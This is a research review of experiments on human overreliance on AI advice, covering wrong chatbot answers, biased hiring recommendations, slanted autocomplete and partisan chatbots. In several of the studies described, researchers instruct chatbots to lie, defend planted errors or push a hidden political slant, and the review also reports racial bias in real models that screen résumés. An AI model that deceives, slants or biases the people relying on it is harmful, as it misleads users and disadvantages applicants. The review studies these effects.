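A person who follows a chatbot's mistake may still be behaving sensibly if the chatbot is usually more accurate than they are. When someone adopts a wrong answer, an experimenter therefore can't easily tell whether they were careless or reasonably deferred to a better-informed adviser.

Several teams have removed the benefit of delegating by making the advice wrong most or all of the time. Advice that is always wrong can only lower a person's score. Following it can still be reasonable, because participants don't know that the researchers chose the errors, and many have had good experiences with chatbots. These experiments show what people do when such experience misleads them, and whether they notice.

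### Five conversations with the same adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level goes down because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its volume once it sinks. Students got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

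Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. To give it a track record, they had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

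In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had never been right persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students received no such feedback. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so the adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row was about as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

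Some of these students would have switched anyway, because the fifth question was one they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of switching by chance from a person's confidence in the first answer, c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

The probability of switching by chance falls from 50% for someone with no idea to zero for someone who is certain. Confidence on the fifth question averaged 21% in the first experiment, so about 40% of people would be expected to switch by chance. The 61% who followed the adviser with the worst record should be compared with that figure.

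The third experiment, with 420 students, set the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so fewer than 3% would have switched by chance. The adviser argued for the wrong answer every time. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a line giving the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

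| What students saw | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, people failed to distinguish between the two advisers. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser.

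Feedback protected people from the adviser with a bad record but not from a good adviser's first mistake. After four of the chatbot's answers had been confirmed as right, two thirds of the students gave up something they knew when the chatbot contradicted it. The feedback had taught them how accurate the chatbot was on average, which didn't help them recognise a particular error. A bias about one group of people would be just as hard to spot.

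Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, unclear or missing. A woman who asks for the salary a chatbot suggested may get it and never learn that the employer would have paid more.

### Errors that people noticed

Students without feedback resisted some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for right answers and 48% of the time when it argued for wrong ones. Yet those who had heard only wrong answers were no more wary on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

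People also followed advisers they said they would not rely on. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong four times rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, shortly after 61% of them had followed it in the experiment. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students on the fifth question, compared with 17% for bare answers. A good record seemed to help both kinds of advice, and the benefit was not significantly larger for conversations. This suggests that students were learning how reliable the chatbot's answers were, not forming a relationship with it. Unlike the bare answers, the conversations offered both reasons and a chance to reply, so the experiment can't show which of these made them more persuasive.

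In the fourth experiment, 263 online participants discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. All of them received feedback. They ended up choosing the answer their adviser argued for in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of conversations with a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start.

GPT-5 also gained more from a good record than human advisers did. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. They probably gained less partly because they had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest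 "isn't even a mile tall". Human experts might have benefited more from a good record.

People resisted wrong answers best when they were both right and confident. Jones and colleagues estimate from all four experiments that a chatbot would persuade 82% of people who are 50% sure of a correct answer and 60% of those who are 90% sure. But confidence was a poor guide to being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

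People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were also somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in this trait. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right at first, but the chatbot changed their minds as often as other students'.

### Giving up "I don't know"

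Jones and colleagues made people choose between two answers. In ordinary life, people can also say they don't know, which leaves them free to look further or ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could say they didn't know.

All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The errors therefore came from gaps in the training data rather than from an inherited bias. The model was Step 3.5 Flash, made by the Chinese company StepFun. Participants did not see the model's name.

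In the first experiment (Study 1a), people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored copies of its answers (Study 1b). This time, the rate of "don't know" answers was 44% without AI and 3% with it. People in the AI group could choose whether to ask for advice, and could still decline to answer after reading it.

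Study 2 added a measure of confidence. When people were not paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it. The advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves, because filling in blanks alone would not have reduced the number of right answers.

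### Paying people to be accurate

The researchers then gave half the participants a reason to hold back. They offered 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". The expected payment for answering a question is:

Expected payment = $0.10 × (chance of being right − chance of being wrong)

This is positive only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right, so everyone else does better to decline. In Study 3, each question came with a reminder of the payment rule. In Study 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as summaries now do in many search engines.

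| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more correct answers. But most still answered questions they should have skipped. Under the payment rule, the average person in Study 2 would have lost about 38 cents over six questions with the AI and about 7 cents without it.

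Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't do so significantly in any of the three experiments. They conclude that people can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to, though the amounts were too small to show what someone would do with a large sum at stake.

Unrequested advice was at least as harmful as requested advice. Unpaid participants in Study 4 got only 7% of the questions right, close to the average of about 6% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. That average is above zero because one of the three stored answers about the turtle in the film *Momo* was "green", which the answer key accepts. Someone who copied everything therefore had a one in three chance of getting one of the six questions right.

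In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered most of them correctly, although all three failed to name the car that the main character drives in an Italian comedy. Consulting one of these models about the films would probably have helped people answer more questions correctly.

Experiments of this kind measure what people do with a wrong answer. Everyday harm also depends on how often chatbots give wrong answers, which the researchers fixed in advance in the experiments, and on how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They also leave open whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually right.

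### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made the advice right on some questions and wrong on others, so the benefit of right advice can be compared directly with the harm of wrong advice. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer uncritically, and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator.

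Their three experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

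The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was instructed to give right answers and 31.5% when it was instructed to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The accuracy formula, f × p + (1 − f) × a, shows how much of the damage simple copying can explain. On the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it 52.8% of the time and followed it on 79.8% of those occasions, so the share of answers they took from it was f = 0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42. Its accuracy was p = 0, and people's own accuracy was a = 0.458:

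Predicted accuracy = 0.42 × 0 + 0.58 × 0.458 = 27%

The actual figure, 31.5%, was slightly better, probably because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer had often worked out the right one. Across the three experiments, they solved the puzzle almost three quarters of the time.

Access to this unreliable chatbot still helped slightly, because it was right about half the time. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, about 5 percentage points more than people without it. The formula predicts that if they had taken the same share of their answers (42%) from a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 66%.

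Confidence rose more than accuracy did. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Receiving more wrong answers didn't significantly lower their confidence.

Shaw and Nave counted as "surrender" every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. That is a strong word, because the count would include people who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Both findings are consistent with people not scrutinizing the answers, but the finding about intelligence is also consistent with people scrutinizing them and missing the error.

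In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy but did not make people who consulted the chatbot noticeably more likely to follow its errors. They followed them 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

The third experiment tried to make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted its right answers a little more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

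Even so, participants with payment and feedback did worse with wrong advice than with none, solving 46% of the puzzles rather than 64%. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues found only modest improvements from payment alone, while Jones and colleagues found a large effect of feedback alone, so the feedback may have helped more. Payment gives people a reason to check an answer, but it doesn't show them that the previous one was wrong.

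### How heavy and light reliers behave

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did while they used a chatbot, since a final answer doesn't show whether someone read the advice carefully before adopting it. The 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them. In its summary of the article, for example, the chatbot wrote that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particulates.

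For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's finished work. For the survival task, it was how much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. Software then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones together. The researchers looked for groups that came mainly from people who relied on the chatbot heavily or lightly, and found five patterns:

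- **Copying:** When planning the trip, heavy reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Light reliers did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading first:** Light reliers often began by reading the task or the article. Several said they had formed an idea of their own answer before they used the chatbot's.
- **Looking back:** In the survival task, heavy reliers returned to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked. Light reliers read it and then ranked the items by themselves.
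- **Editing:** Heavy reliers scrolled quickly to a prominent part of the page and moved large blocks of text. Light reliers changed particular words and sentences.
- **Hesitating, then accepting:** Some heavy reliers paused for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but adopted its answer in the end.

The last pattern suggests that overreliance is not always thoughtless. One person objected that there is no air on the moon, and another discussed a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These people had noticed a possible problem, but they raised it with the chatbot that had made the error instead of checking elsewhere. The pattern came from only nine people, so it may not be common.

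The copying pattern comes partly from how overreliance was measured, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error scores higher unless they remove the error. The conditions also encouraged shortcuts. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who didn't take the work seriously. Someone who copied quickly in the experiment might be more careful with their own travel plans.

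Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose that software could respond to such behaviour as it happens, for instance by highlighting pasted names and figures so that the user checks them. They did not test this, and they had too little data to build a model that predicts who is relying too much on a chatbot.

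## Racially biased hiring recommendations and the people who follow them

People who adopted the planted errors in these experiments hurt only their own results, but biased hiring advice harms applicants who never see it. An employer's software may favour some applicants because of their race, and the others have no way of finding out. Many employers rely on their staff to catch such problems. In a survey mentioned in a University of Washington news release, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

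This safeguard works only if reviewers overrule biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. The researchers simulated the recommendations but based some of them on the bias of real models.

### The screening task

In the study, 528 people in the United States completed 1,526 usable scenarios. In each scenario, they read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth lacked the qualifications for the job. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers picked histories that other people had rated as about equally good. The résumés signalled race through names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union.

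Participants who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often they chose two White men, which unbiased participants would do about half the time. Eight of the 16 jobs had high pay and status, such as computer systems analyst, and the other eight had low pay and status, such as housekeeper.

Participants first chose candidates without AI. In three further scenarios, a green tick or red cross showed whether the AI recommended each candidate. The neutral version recommended one White man and one man from the other group. The severely biased version recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

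The researchers based the moderately biased version on the measured bias of three real language models that can match résumés to job descriptions. They combined the work histories with different names and memberships to make 16,384 résumés, had each model rank them by how closely they matched the job, and looked at the top 10%. For high-status jobs, White men took 83.5% of these places when competing with Black men, 76.5% with Asian men and 61% with Hispanic men. The models favoured White men for low-status jobs too. Some participants saw recommendations with this degree of bias, and others saw the same degree in reverse.

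All three models were built on the same pretrained model, so they may share its bias. The researchers did not trace that bias to the training data.

### How closely people followed the recommendations

The table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which people chose two White men:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
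| Moderate bias toward White men | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias toward White men | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral recommendations, people chose candidates from the two groups at similar rates. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices closely matched the AI's, with no significant difference. They resisted severe bias slightly more, but for high-status jobs they still chose the AI's preferred group about 90% of the time. This happened whichever group the AI preferred, so prejudice against one group can't explain it.

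The 90% figure overstates the AI's influence, since about half of these choices would have gone the same way without it. For high-status jobs, severe bias toward White men raised the share of choices favouring them from 49.3% to 90.4%. That increase of 41.1 percentage points is 81% of the largest possible increase, 50.7 points. The same calculation for low-status jobs gives 74% when the AI favoured White men and 67% when it favoured the other group.

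Following the AI was not obviously careless. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, so people could use a recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing weaker candidates. Each person also saw only one severely biased scenario, where the two ticks beside White candidates could have been a coincidence. A hundred such pairs would have ruled that out. A reviewer who judges applications one at a time may have a good reason for each decision and still pass on the bias. Similarly, a woman who asks for salary advice can't tell from one answer that men receive higher figures.

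It is uncertain how closely professional recruiters would follow such a system. The participants came from an online panel, the jobs were hypothetical and no real applicant could lose out, although participants with hiring experience behaved much like the rest. All the candidates were men. The AI gave its recommendations as ticks and crosses, not in conversation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations changed more minds than bare answers did, so a chatbot might have more influence. But if it had to explain why it preferred one of two equal candidates, weak reasons might make a reviewer suspicious.

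### Low opinions of the advice, and a test of hidden associations

Some participants said afterwards that the AI's recommendations were poor, yet their choices had shifted. When the AI recommended only non-White men for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose two White men than without AI.

Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias that contradicted the stereotypes changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias matching the stereotypes was easier to notice. They cite a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations after noticing bias in them. These comparisons were exploratory, and people gave their opinions only after finishing the task, so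 some may have formed them too late to affect their choices.

The researchers also tried an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. People sort words and faces or names into categories as fast as they can by pressing keys. If they are quicker when "White" and "high status" share a key than when "White" and "low status" do, the test counts this as an association between "White" and "high status". About half of the participants took the test before screening candidates, and the others took it afterwards.

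Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher. The University of Washington release describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is too strong. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues don't report that the test significantly changed how closely people followed the AI. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the recommendations.

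### Bias that remains without the AI

A reviewer who works with a biased system for months might come to share its bias, and would then be a poor check on it. Vicente and Matute (2023) found early evidence of this effect in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells.

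In their second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, and people without it misclassified 6%. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second group. This happened even though 58% of the first group had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. They may have learned a wrong rule from it or needed time to start looking carefully again.

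In a third experiment, some people did the task alone before receiving the AI's help. Their error rate on these samples rose from 7% without the help to 37% with it, so practice did not protect them.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also studied how an AI learns its bias from people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified the groups as more sad 65% of the time.

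The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a picture does little to predict a person's answer, the best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time. A chatbot that always chose the most likely pronoun for a nurse would amplify bias in the same way.

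Fifty new participants then worked with the network that had learned from people's answers. They gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they could not copy it. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61.4% in the last round. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant change. Part of this difference came from the label, since people picked up less of the network's bias when the researchers said its answers came from a person.

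Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a real image generator, which produced White men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six people who differed in race and sex. They picked a White man in 32% of trials before seeing any of the generated images and in 38% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

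This is evidence that a real model's bias can change people's judgments, though the change was small and the researchers measured it immediately. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long such effects last. In a task with moving dots, by contrast, people's own estimates improved after they worked with an accurate algorithm.

Warnings can weaken a biased AI's influence on people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. These students misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI was biased, compared with 29% for students who were told nothing about its accuracy. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

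### Human review as a legal safeguard

European law relies partly on human review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone, and its AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Vicente and Matute point out that such laws don't define adequate supervision or say what skills a reviewer needs. If a law requires only that a person review the recommendations, an employer could comply by having someone click through them, as participants in the screening experiment could have done.

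Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that policies calling for a human reviewer are not enough. They want more funding for assessing the effects of AI systems, and laws that cover unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. Their experiment supports testing a system and its reviewers together, because a reviewer who chooses fairly alone may not do so with the system's advice.

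For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at adding numbers or had repaid more money in an earlier experiment.

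Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with similar characteristics. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI reversed it. A reviewer can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence pushes many decisions in the same direction.

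The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also affected their choices, about as much with AI as without it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

### Recruiters who produced fairer lists

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce bias comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through this list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. The researchers compared how often women and men were selected:

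Parity ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected

The ratio is the rate at which women were selected divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. Automatically contacting the software's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the software's list reached 0.81, and those who looked at it first reached 0.85. In this second group, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates contacted from the list and 0.88 for those the recruiters found afterwards.

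Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The improvement over the software's own choices is better supported, because it also appears when looking only at jobs where recruiters used the list. However, the ratio counts everyone with an available CV, qualified or not, so a figure below 1 doesn't by itself show discrimination.

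Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters may just have used criteria less closely tied to gender than the software's, rather than correcting a bias they had noticed. They had another advantage over the participants in the screening experiment, because they could look for candidates beyond the AI's suggestions.

Overruling software more often is not a good goal in itself. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The review argues that human involvement is weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

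Better information could include a warning about the decisions most likely to be biased. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that scores the bias in each automated decision. Checking the 5% of decisions with the highest scores found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, while checking 5% at random found 6%. Using the scores would make much better use of reviewers' time, but reviewers would still have to be willing to overrule the recommendation.

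## Slanted writing suggestions and political chatbots

An employer's reviewer knows that the software has made a recommendation, but political slant is easier to miss because it can appear as a suggested ending for one's own sentence or as a chatbot's choice of which facts to emphasise. In most experiments on its effects, the researchers built the slant into the model. A few studies have tested whether the slants already present in released models also influence people.

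### Essays written with slanted autocomplete

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested whether slanted autocomplete suggestions change writers' opinions as well as their text. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays in a custom-built word processor.

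In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another was shown suggestions of about 24 words as they wrote, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received the slanted suggestions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so reading the arguments doesn't fully explain the shift.

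The first experiment compared opinions only after the essay. To address this weakness, the second recorded its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes someone who typed "In my view" and saw a suggested ending saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. Participants' opinions again moved toward the position the suggestions favored, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

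About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them. Each suggestion may well have seemed reasonable, since the constitutional argument against the death penalty is standard. Writers could have detected the slant only by noticing that the tool never suggested arguments for the other side.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others right after, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

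Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from their essays, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. In the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. The third explanation fits this result best, because their essays contained none of the model's words. The experiments could not separate the explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

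### Conversations with partisan chatbots

A chatbot has more opportunity to argue for a position when someone asks it about politics. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used either a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative.

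In the first task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model reduced support for topics that liberals usually favour, and the liberal model did the same for topics that conservatives usually favour. Both effects appeared among members of both parties.

People seldom have firm views on such topics, but most have some idea of what a city should spend money on. In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four areas. They sent the chatbot a first budget, discussed it and then submitted a final one. The table shows how the budgets changed when people used a model with the opposite leaning, in percentage points of the total:

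| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every change went in the direction of the model's slant. Compared with the neutral model, the changes were significant for education in both parties, for veteran services among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans. The money was imaginary, though, and people may have thought the researchers expected them to revise a budget after asking for feedback.

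Of the people who used a partisan model, 54% recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that those who did were less swayed by it, although a study this small could miss a modest difference. The partisan models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model emphasised fairness and equality.

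Appeals to values can also put people off. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but appealed to different values. On average, people moved toward the chatbot's position, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted hardened their original position. The study was exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or did not complete enough of the task to be included.

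### A warning that named the other party

Fisher and colleagues' participants had to notice the bias for themselves. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear about bias in advance. Each of the 2,144 American participants held an economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a US citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, had three turns to persuade them of the consensus among economists. The chatbot was arguing for the better-supported answer, so people who resisted it kept their misconception.

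Beforehand, some people saw a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the views of the party they opposed. A third group read the same warning along with true details that linked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party, and saw a photograph of Altman with one of its leaders. The table includes a figure for the general notice based on the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*:

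| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| General notice that AI may be biased | About 1.17 |
| Warning that the training data favoured the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning plus details about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one. In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what the chatbot wrote.

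One likely reason this warning worked and the autocomplete warning failed is that this one named a political opponent. As Naaman describes it, the autocomplete warning told people to be careful because the AI would be biased. That sounds closer to DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice, which also made no significant difference. When a warning names the other party, people know which way to correct and have a motive to do so.

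A suspicious person can also argue back in a conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people who knew a chatbot was meant to persuade them argued against it more and changed their minds less. An autocomplete tool presents no argument to answer, so writers can only ignore its suggestions, and the views of people who did so still shifted.

The two results may also be more similar than they look. Even the strongest warning reduced the chatbot's effect by only 28%. If a warning had reduced the half-point shift from autocomplete by the same proportion, the difference would have been only 0.14 points, which an experiment with 1,097 people in several groups could easily miss. Testing the same warning on users of both tools would help to settle the question.

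### The slant of released models

DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Republicans that the training data leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. The claim that it leans left has more support. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in the four pretraining datasets, and about 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in the two post-training datasets, both from OLMo 3.

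The researchers also measured where each dataset stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

Stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support a larger welfare state and 40 oppose it, the stance is (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.2. Ceron and colleagues compared these stances with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was already strong in OLMo 3 before post-training.

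This figure is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. It rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the pretraining datasets were so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say the correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

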